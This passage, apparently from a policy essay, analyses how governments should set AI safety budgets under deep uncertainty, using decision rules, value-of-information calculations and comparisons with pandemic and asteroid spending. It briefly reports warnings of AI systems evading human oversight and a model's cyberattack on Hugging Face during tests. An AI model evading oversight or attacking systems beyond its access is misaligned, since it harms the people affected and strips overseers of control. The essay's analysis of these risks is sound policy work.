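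Averaging also limits this doubt, up to a point. Suppose she thinks a programme has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of removing 1 per cent of the risk. She should expect it to remove 0.1 per cent, just as a small chance that the alarmed experts are right keeps her overall probability of catastrophe above zero. But unlike a probability, a programme's effect can be negative. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the programme speeds up dangerous development and adds 2 per cent to the risk, the expected gains and losses cancel, and she should expect no net benefit. Doubt about effectiveness can therefore justify a budget of zero on expected value alone, even if she doesn't think catastrophe is nearly impossible.

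For this reason it is the better defence of small budgets, and it is a very good argument against spending 1 per cent of GDP. No one has shown that a government could spend that much on AI safety, about $310 billion a year, without wasting most of it, and Jones's model does not support spending that much once its units are made consistent.

The defence is much weaker against a budget of $100 million a year. Such a budget breaks even if it removes one part in 600 of the risk at the superforecasters' estimate, or one part in 4,700 at the experts' estimate. On Jones's curve it would remove only one part in 90,000, well short of both, but Jones never meant the curve to describe sums this small. An official who rejects the increase because she doubts its effectiveness has to explain why she expects two hundred more people testing and studying the most advanced systems to achieve too little to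 break even. She may have a reason for some programmes, for example that a grant would mainly improve a company's product. She would need a different reason to reject independent tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, since these add little to anyone's capabilities. Doubt about effectiveness is a reason to choose between programmes, and it can justify a small total only if she has looked at the available ones and found few worth funding.

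## Choosing a budget when no probability is trusted

Break-even probabilities, shrinkage and models of optimal spending all require the official to have some view of how likely a catastrophe is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no figure deserves her trust, she still has to recommend a sum. Economists call her situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes it as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, and notes that decision science has no agreed way to analyse uncertain catastrophes. The competing methods' recommendations differ much more on restricting AI than on funding research on it.

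### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

One proposal is to ask experts how much they don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star.
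- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. It is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack a star.
- **Ignorance** is the gap between them, here 3/6, for the three unseen sides.

If asked for a single probability, the same person might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides she has seen. Lohn's formula calculates an expert's probability in the same way, as *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), where *C* is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen and *N* is the expert's certainty that it won't, and ignorance does not affect the result.

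Lohn applies this to the sceptics and concerned participants in the forecasting tournament's sequel, whose median probabilities began at 0.1 and 25 per cent. The following figures would produce those two probabilities:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
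| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these figures, the groups agree exactly about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for such figures. He thinks their actual beliefs probably did differ. The concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

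The extra figures show how far new evidence could change each group's probability of catastrophe. If research turned one percentage point of the concerned group's ignorance into evidence against catastrophe, their probability would fall from 25 to about 4 per cent. If it turned the same amount into evidence for catastrophe, their probability would rise to about 88 per cent. The sceptics' probability of 0.1 per cent would hardly change with the evidence against catastrophe and would rise to about 2 per cent with the evidence for it.

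Lohn concedes that his method also tries to "quantify the unknowable", and that officials should distrust experts' reports of the strength of evidence as much as their probabilities. Analysts also have more practice with probabilities. Combining experts' judgments is especially awkward. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined belief is 32 per cent and their combined plausibility 100 per cent. If both treat it as evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2 per cent, and another gives 3 per cent with a plausibility of 32 per cent. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. His main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, and he does not promise greater accuracy.

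He also remarks that so much ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". This would reverse the usual sceptical argument that ignorance is a reason to wait. But high plausibility is a weak reason to spend money, because any claim that nobody has investigated is highly plausible in this sense, even a silly one. The figures also don't determine a sum. The spending test gives budgets that differ by a factor of about 2,000, depending on whether it uses the concerned group's belief or their plausibility. The official therefore also needs a decision rule.

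### Preparing for the worst case

The best-known rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald adapted it from game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that he treated uncertainty as an opponent who always makes the most harmful move.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the appeal of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Building on John Rawls, Gardiner argues that maximin is sensible when reliable probabilities are missing, when the chooser cares little about what she might gain by taking the risk, and when the risky option has a possible outcome she could hardly accept. He adds that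 the threat must be credible.

A larger research and testing budget fits these conditions well because it gives up very little. An extra $100 million a year costs each American about 30 cents. Restricting AI fits them badly. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He argues that a regulator should consider the best cases too, since a new technology may bring "miracles". In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he thought it could make sense when nobody can assign probabilities.

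In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also defends a milder rule, that governments should take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay action when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and uncertainty differs from measurable risk. Only the third reason depends on probabilities being unknown, so an official who trusted the surveys could still accept the rule.

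The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious threats before the evidence is complete. The version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 forbids using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. An equivalent rule for AI would contradict the claim that doubt justifies waiting, but someone would still have to show that the measures were cost-effective.

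The usual objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that every option carries risks. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that anyone who tried to be cautious about everything would have to forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". For example, halting AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also prevent the discovery of a cure for a common disease. This is a strong objection to a halt but a weak one to a testing budget, unless the funded research itself speeds up dangerous development.

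*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) raises an objection that matters more for budgets, which is that officials can't use precautionary rules to decide which measures to choose or how much to spend. No policy rules out the worst pandemic, so maximin cannot rank the policies, and a looser principle offers little more guidance than "Do something!" The same problem arises with AI, because extinction remains possible at every budget. Strictly applied, maximin would favour spending nothing, because the worst outcome of a $10 billion programme is extinction with the $10 billion also spent.

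One repair is to choose whatever does best if the highest credible estimate of the risk is true. But someone has to decide which estimates are credible, and Phillips-Robins observes that any threshold of plausibility reintroduces probabilities. The repaired rule can also be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent. If it followed the rule, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for ordinary dangers that are 90 per cent likely.

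Phillips-Robins also argues, as in the flood barrier example, that every choice implies a probability. Sunstein replies that one could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but that the dogs would still face real uncertainty. He nonetheless thinks that pure uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

### Minimising the largest regret

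Another rule, which takes account of the downsides of caution, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret* here means the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the chooser could have achieved by knowing the truth.

Sunstein gives an example of two options without known probabilities. The first yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and the second yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first because its worst result is better. But if both options do well in the same circumstances and badly in the same circumstances, someone who chose the first would miss out on 5 points when things go well, while someone who chose the second would lose only 1 extra point when things go badly, so minimising regret favours the second.

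To apply this to AI, suppose that the extinction risk over the next decade is either negligible or 5 per cent, and that nobody can say which is more likely. In the break-even table, averting certain extinction is worth $1.17 quadrillion, so a 5 per cent risk is an expected loss of $58.5 trillion. A research programme costs $10 billion and removes 1 per cent of the risk. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a halt to advanced AI development removes half of the risk but costs $20 trillion in lost benefits.

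| Choice | Loss if the risk is negligible | Loss if the risk is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | None | $58.5 trillion | $9.25 trillion |
| Research programme | $0.01 trillion | $57.93 trillion | $8.68 trillion |
| Halt | $20 trillion | $49.25 trillion | $20 trillion |

Preparing for the higher risk means choosing the halt, and minimising regret means choosing the research programme. Someone who maximised expected value and thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that the risk was 5 per cent would choose no new spending.

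The regret rule strongly supports research budgets. If the only alternative to the programme is doing nothing, the largest regret from funding it is $10 billion and the largest from refusing is $575 billion. Whether the rule supports restrictions depends on their cost. In this example, it would favour the halt if the lost benefits were less than about $14 trillion. Maximin, applied to the higher risk, would favour the halt if they were less than about $29 trillion, nearly a year's American output.

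The best-known objection to minimising regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the list also included a total ban that removed all the risk and cost $35 trillion. If the risk were 5 per cent, the ban would be the best choice, which would raise the programme's largest regret to $22.9 trillion. The largest regret would still be $20 trillion for the halt and would be $35 trillion for the ban, so minimising the largest regret would mean choosing the halt instead of the programme. An official could therefore steer the recommendation by adding a bad proposal to the list.

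The rule also ignores how likely each possibility is, so it would recommend the $10 billion programme even if the 5 per cent figure came from a single unreliable source. As with maximin, someone has to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

### Policies that help at every estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor take a third approach, robustness, when they advise choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* lists "no regret" policies that would be useful whatever happens with AI, including more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and more funding for research on AI risks. They think compromise is healthy in research funding, though they would spend more of the money on neglected questions, such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI.

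Most restrictions fail the test in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. The paper argues that limiting who can obtain powerful models would leave the market to a few companies, and that a flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it. It estimates that such limits would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are not far behind the leading ones. The paper considers an intervention "extraordinary", and therefore harder to justify, if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A bigger testing budget passed by a legislature does none of these things.

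Robustness can also give a rough limit on spending if the official accepts a range of probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead even if nobody can say which benefit is most likely, because even the lowest exceeds the cost. Suppose the official will say only that the extinction risk this decade is between 0.01 and 5 per cent. A budget of $100 million a year that removes 1 per cent of the risk breaks even if the risk is about 0.008 per cent, so it is worth funding at every probability in her range. A budget of $1 billion a year with the same effect breaks even at about 0.08 per cent, which is inside the range, so the rule does not settle whether to fund it.

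If a policymaker won't rule out a zero risk of catastrophe, the spending has to be justified by its other benefits. At $7 million for each death prevented, a budget of $100 million a year would need to prevent about 14 expected deaths a year from misuse of AI, or equivalent damage from hacking. That is a modest target for a national testing institute. A budget of $10 billion a year would need to prevent about 1,400 expected deaths a year, which is much harder to defend without appealing to catastrophe.

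The main weakness of robustness, as with the sprinklers, is that it rules out any policy that only a serious risk would justify, because such a policy fails at the lowest estimate. Robustness is also hard to follow consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open releases of AI models, which they think will help if AI is an ordinary technology, but they admit this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to promote open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. This may be reasonable advice, but the policy would not help at every estimate, so they must be treating one possibility as more likely than the other.

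### The value of finding out

Minimising regret and seeking robustness can both favour research, but neither measures how much it is worth. That is the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Calculating it requires probabilities, which a strict sceptic will not supply, although very rough ones can be enough.

Suppose the official who must decide on the $10 billion programme faces a 1 per cent chance that the extinction risk is 5 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance that it is negligible.

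1. If the risk is 5 per cent, removing a hundredth of it is worth $585 billion.
2. There is only a 1 per cent chance of that, so the programme's expected benefit is about $5.9 billion. It costs $10 billion, so it fails the spending test.
3. If she could learn the truth first, she would pay for the programme only when the risk was real, and would then gain $575 billion after costs. A 1 per cent chance of that gain is worth about $5.8 billion.
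4. A study with a 5 per cent chance of revealing the truth is worth a twentieth as much, or about $290 million.

So she can doubt the danger enough to reject the programme and still have good reason to spend 29 times CAISI's annual budget on a study.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a sceptic may distrust it as much as any survey estimate. The table shows how the study's value changes with that figure.

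| Chance that the risk is 5% | Best choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Reject the programme | $2.9 million |
| 0.1% | Reject the programme | $29 million |
| 1% | Reject the programme | $290 million |
| 10% | Fund the programme | $450 million |
| 50% | Fund the programme | $250 million |

If the chance is above about 1.7 per cent, the programme passes the spending test without a study. The study is then valuable because it might show that the danger is negligible and save the $10 billion. A $10 million study is worth buying at any chance between about 0.035 and 98 per cent, so an official who could not choose a number within that range could still approve it.

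The result also holds if the research is sometimes wrong. Suppose an investigation always detected a real danger but raised a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there was none. Its value would fall only from $5.8 billion to $5.3 billion, because a false alarm wastes $10 billion while a correct alarm gains $575 billion.

### When research comes too late

The weakest number in the example is the study's 5 per cent chance of success. Some questions become much clearer with more observation. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is a similar question, because research could show whether the assumptions behind it hold for real systems. They contrast it with nuclear war, whose probability depends mostly on events that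 nobody can foresee.

Yet in the same essay they say evidence is unlikely to resolve the deeper disagreements about AI. If they are right, 5 per cent may be far too high. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing the truth, the study would be worth about $6 million.

Research can also produce an answer too late to be useful. The AI Futures Project expects runaway AI self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. If it began in three, a five-year study would be worthless for this decision. Even if the risk were spread evenly over a decade, an answer that arrived halfway through would be worth only about half as much, because half the danger would already have passed. American guidance on regulation lets an agency put off a decision while it gathers data, but warns that delay has costs. Sunstein notes that an agency without enough information to decide will usually also lack the information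 to calculate those costs.

A study is also worth nothing if its result would not change what the government does. Ministers might ignore an alarm, or might want to act but have nobody to run the programme. This is a reason to build some capacity in advance. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays a small sum for the right to buy shares at a fixed price. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar case for keeping governments' options open while the effects of very powerful AI remain uncertain. A testing institute with experienced staff and access to the leading models is an option of this kind, since no government could hire two hundred specialists in the month after an alarm.

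If research can't settle the question in time, the official has to decide on the programme without an answer. At a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real, spending the $10 billion still has a lower expected value than not spending it, but it is still the choice that minimises regret. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this will sometimes mean taking too many precautions.

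## Testing whether doubt is what keeps budgets low

The claim that doubt about the probabilities keeps AI safety budgets low is a claim about causes, so a decision rule can't settle it, but we can test its predictions. If it is true, we would expect officials to mention this doubt when they explain their decisions, governments to spend close to what cost-benefit analysis recommends on catastrophes whose probabilities are well known, and budgets to change when the evidence changes.

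### What officials say

British ministers do express doubt. In December 2025 the government told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. A month later it said people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

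However, ministers used this uncertainty to justify having a testing institute, not to keep it small. The December answer added that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base. In February 2026 a written question asked whether the modelling of risks from the most advanced AI was adequate. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in March that part of AISI's job was to make the evaluation of such risks more rigorous, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His reply is close to the value-of-information argument, though he did not say how much the information was worth.

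Senior American officials have been blunter. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That August, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". These remarks are the best evidence that scepticism affects American policy. But both men were dismissing the danger rather than discounting estimates they found unreliable, and neither was explaining a budget. The same administration later asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $10 million to $27 million.

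Congress explains its spending choices in terms of scarcity. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing "competing priorities" with "limited resources". The bill covers $81 billion, about 8,000 times CAISI's budget, so senators may never have discussed the office's funding at length. The committee's shorter summary justifies money for NIST as a way to keep the United States at the forefront of AI and other technologies.

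At the House Science Committee's session in June 2026, Representative Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" but said the right sum was not yet known. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was unclear, according to Roll Call. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but did not want the funding level to hold up the bill. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported $100 million, FedScoop reports. The doubts lawmakers expressed were about the cost of the work and the politics of the bill.

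Advocates of bigger budgets rarely rely on probabilities either. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators for more money, mainly to preserve American technological leadership. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated CAISI's needs without using a probability of catastrophe. It added up the cost of the staff, computing power and contracts CAISI would need for the tasks the administration has given it, and arrived at $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version.

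Advocates may avoid probabilities because they expect lawmakers to disbelieve them. Doubt could then keep budgets low without anyone mentioning it. Private advice to ministers may also be more candid than their speeches. The public statements therefore cannot rule out doubt as a cause, though they do show that it is not the reason officials usually give.

### Pandemics and asteroids

Pandemics make a good comparison because their frequency can be estimated from history. Shulman and Thornley use figures of one pandemic like COVID-19 per century and a cost to the United States of $16 trillion, which give an expected loss of $160 billion a year. That may be too low, because the $16 trillion estimate, made in October 2020, assumes 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million.

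In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years to protect against biological threats, or about $17.6 billion a year. The plan would have broken even if it removed 11 per cent of the risk of another COVID-19, but Congress did not provide the money. The main federal programmes for developing and stockpiling drugs, vaccines and equipment against pandemics and biological attacks received roughly $3 billion in fiscal 2024. Wider definitions of biodefence give larger totals, but Shulman and Thornley's argument supports spending up to $32 billion a year on measures that would remove a fifth of the risk.

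The government did give doubt as its reason for one later cut. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that the vaccines did not protect people well enough against respiratory infections. This was doubt about the vaccines' effectiveness, and the department did not say that another pandemic was unlikely.

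A well-grounded probability is therefore not enough to bring spending up to the recommended level, and whatever holds down pandemic budgets could also hold down AI budgets. Doubt might still be an additional cause, which would help explain why AI's shortfall is larger. Pandemic spending of $3 billion is about a tenth of $32 billion, while CAISI's budget is about a sixtieth of what the superforecasters' estimate would support if the money removed 1 per cent of the risk. The newness of the field might also explain the difference, and both ratios depend on guesses about what the spending would achieve.

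Scientists know the risk from large asteroids even better. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the long-run chance of being hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 6,000 a century. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of these asteroids and tracked their orbits, which lowers the estimated chance for the next hundred years to about 1 in 120,000. If such an impact would kill a tenth of all Americans, then on the cautious values in the break-even table, removing the risk for a decade was worth about $195 million a year before astronomers searched for these asteroids. Removing the remaining risk is worth about $10 million a year.

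Spending moved in the opposite direction. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's programme for finding dangerous asteroids had received $4 million in fiscal 2009 and $40 million in fiscal 2014. By the mid-2020s NASA was spending roughly $250 million a year on planetary defence, much of it on a space telescope. The recent budgets are easier to defend than this comparison suggests, because smaller asteroids are far more common and could still destroy a city, and because a completed survey protects people for many decades. But growing confidence in the probability cannot explain the increase, since the risk from the largest asteroids was already well understood when the budget was $4 million. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than a thousand people, probably explains some of it. The search budget roughly doubled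 in the next fiscal year.

### Whether budgets followed the evidence

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have given governments little reason to change their budgets since 2023. The median AI researcher put the probability at 5 per cent in a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, and at 5 per cent again in 2023. The 2026 expert panel was no more worried than the tournament's experts had been.

Official warnings, by contrast, have become more specific. In November 2023 Britain, the United States and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has since warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". AISI has described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", a phrase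 that Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, read to ministers in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a national security threat (Fortune, 2026).

During these years CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million, and Britain planned a slightly smaller budget for AISI. IFP puts CAISI's actual resources in 2026 at $15 million because it counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund. Some smaller budgets did grow. The Alignment Project, a consortium through which AISI supports research on making AI follow people's intentions, had £15 million to distribute in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and up to £27 million by March.

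Britain announced its large increase in October 2026, with an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package to security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused during tests. If the £120 million covers the three years to 2029/30, AISI's annual budget will rise from £60 million to about £100 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million of the £621 million in itemised spending as security funding. AISI gets 29 per cent of that £415 million, and the rest is for biosecurity and defences against hacking.

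The government waited until something went wrong, then put most of the new money into dangers with precedents. A government that distrusted forecasts but trusted incidents might behave this way, so the October increase is some evidence that doubt had held the budget down. The increase is equally consistent with ministers wanting to respond to alarming news. The government's statement gave an economic reason, that Britain would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses could withstand the new threats.

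Doubt explains the American record less well. American officials knew of the same incidents, and Obernolte cited one of them, an OpenAI model's cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, at the July hearing. Yet the renamed CAISSI still had $10 million a year in November. IFP points out that officials prepared the White House's $27 million request before Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the request was not a response to the new models' hacking abilities.

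The federal government did respond in other ways. According to Newsday, President Trump signed an order in June that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. In September he signed an accord with six companies. A flat budget therefore does not show that officials ignored or disbelieved the evidence.

### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

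Politicians may underspend on prevention because voters do not reward it. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using American election results and federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If they are right, voters give politicians an incentive to favor relief even where preparedness would do more good.

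Later work supports the part about relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe floods raised the governing party's share of the vote by 7 percentage points in the affected areas that year, and that a quarter of the gain remained at the next election, in 2005. But a study of relief cannot show how voters would have treated a government that prevented the flood.

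Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer a reason why voters might behave this way without being short-sighted. In their 2019 model, voters cannot easily tell whether a politician who spends money on prevention is responding to a real danger or wasting the money for private benefit. After a disaster, anyone can see that people need relief. The doubt in this explanation is the voters', and it concerns the politician's motives as well as the size of the danger.

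AI safety should suffer badly from this problem, because voters can't see a prevented catastrophe. But the theory better explains why politicians gain little from such spending than why they would refuse it. An extra $100 million a year would cost each American 30 cents, and few would change their vote over that. The theory also can't explain why British ministers, who face voters too, spend so much more than American politicians.

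### National self-interest and competition

Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and Britain less than 1 per cent, so a government that counts only its own residents ignores nearly all the lives its spending might save. But Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions.

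But the break-even table already leaves foreigners out, and on the superforecasters' undiscounted estimate it still supports a larger budget than CAISI receives. To explain a budget below that level, we have to suppose that each government hopes another will do the work. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser studied this kind of free-riding in military alliances in 1966 and found that the larger members tended to pay more than their share. In AI safety, the United States is the larger country but spends a smaller fraction of its budget than Britain does. IFP calculates that it would have to spend $850 million a year to match the fraction Britain spends on AISI.

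American officials can learn from British tests without paying for them, and both countries belong to an international network on AI measurement that AISI coordinates. So free-riding may still occur, but with the larger country relying on the smaller one, the reverse of the usual pattern. Agreements to share the cost are also harder to reach while the United States opposes international control of AI. Its delegation repeated that position in India in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

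Officials talk about competition with other states far more than about free-riding. Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, and Sacks wrote around the same time that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026). In the Lords, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, said that leading in the development and use of AI was the way to "keep us safest of all". British spending reflects the same priority. By June the government was committing £1.6 billion to the country's own AI industry and hardware, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about 27 times AISI's annual budget at the time, though the £1.6 billion is not an annual sum.

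Competition is a good explanation for reluctance to restrict AI companies but a weaker one for a small testing budget, because testing slows a company down only if somebody acts on the results. The letter from the 26 organisations and IFP's proposal both use rivalry with China or American leadership as an argument for giving CAISI more funding.

Industry influence has the same limitation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed state laws on AI. Their backing is strong evidence that parts of the industry will spend heavily to avoid rules, but it is no evidence that they oppose public testing. The software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, signed the letter asking for a larger CAISI budget.

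### Making companies pay

A government can also keep its budget small by having companies pay for safety, as the White House did in its September 2026 accord. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards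 in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House has considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The companies will pay the auditors, so the fees won't appear in a federal budget. If the audits work, the United States will get more safety than CAISI's $10 million pays for, and a small public budget may partly reflect a choice about who should pay. There is a good case for charging the companies, since they create the risk and profit from the product. But an auditor depends on the company for its fee and its access, so somebody independent still has to check the audits.

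The accord came too late to explain the earlier budgets. President Biden's 2023 order had already required companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. CAISI's funding was $10 million both before and after. If public money had been a substitute for duties on companies, one would expect the budget to have risen when the duty ended. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for the new biosecurity laboratory, alongside a government investment of half that amount.

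Habit may explain CAISI's budget better than any of these theories. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that legislators seldom review a programme from scratch and mostly adjust last year's figure. A budget that stays the same for three years fits this well. But the administration could have given CAISI more without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and its managers have considerable discretion over roughly 70 per cent of it. Giving CAISI $84 million would take about a tenth of that discretionary money. The administration left the money where it was, which suggests that AI testing was a low priority, and private scepticism could be one reason.

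### Why a budget does not reveal a probability

The town council that rejected a flood barrier acted as though a flood were unlikely, whatever its members believed. The American budget similarly implies a probability of extinction, but the figure depends almost entirely on the other terms in the spending test. The table gives the probability over ten years at which present spending breaks even.

| What the analyst assumes | Break-even probability |
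|---|---|
| CAISI's $10 million removes 1% of the risk, with the current VSL and a 3% discount rate | 1 in 350,000 |
| CAISI's $10 million removes 1% of the risk, with a $7 million VSL and a 7% discount rate | 1 in 120,000 |
| The same values, but it removes 0.1% | 1 in 12,000 |
| The same values, but safety spending includes all NIST work on AI and all export control ($291 million) and removes 0.1% | 1 in 400 |
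| The same values, but CAISI's $10 million removes only what Jones's curve implies | 1 in 13 |

The highest figure is more than 25,000 times the lowest. An advocate could cite the top row to accuse the government of thinking extinction almost impossible, while a defender could cite the bottom row to claim that it already spends as if extinction were a serious threat.

Even if every other term were settled, a government's budget would imply only a range for the probability it assigns to catastrophe. A government that funds $10 million but refuses $100 million shows only that it thinks the first $10 million is worth spending and the next $90 million is not. If, as in the earlier example, the first $10 million removes 0.5 per cent of the risk and the next $90 million removes another 0.5 per cent, its probability would be between 1 in 58,000 and 1 in 6,500.

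Members of a legislature also don't share a single set of beliefs that a budget could reveal. For CAISI's next budget, House appropriators proposed $15 million, the White House $27 million and Obernolte $100 million. If each sum removed 1 per cent of the risk, the proposals would break even at extinction probabilities of about 1 in 78,000, 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 12,000 respectively. The White House and the appropriators were dividing different sums of money among different programmes, so their proposals don't show that the White House thinks extinction almost twice as likely as the appropriators do. The final figure will be a compromise that may match no participant's view of the risk.

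The method can mislead badly when applied to pandemics. If the $17.6 billion a year that the Biden administration requested would have cut the risk of another COVID-19 by a fifth, it was worth spending at any annual probability of such a pandemic above 0.55 per cent. Congress refused the money while COVID-19 was still killing Americans, acting as though such a pandemic came less than once in 180 years.
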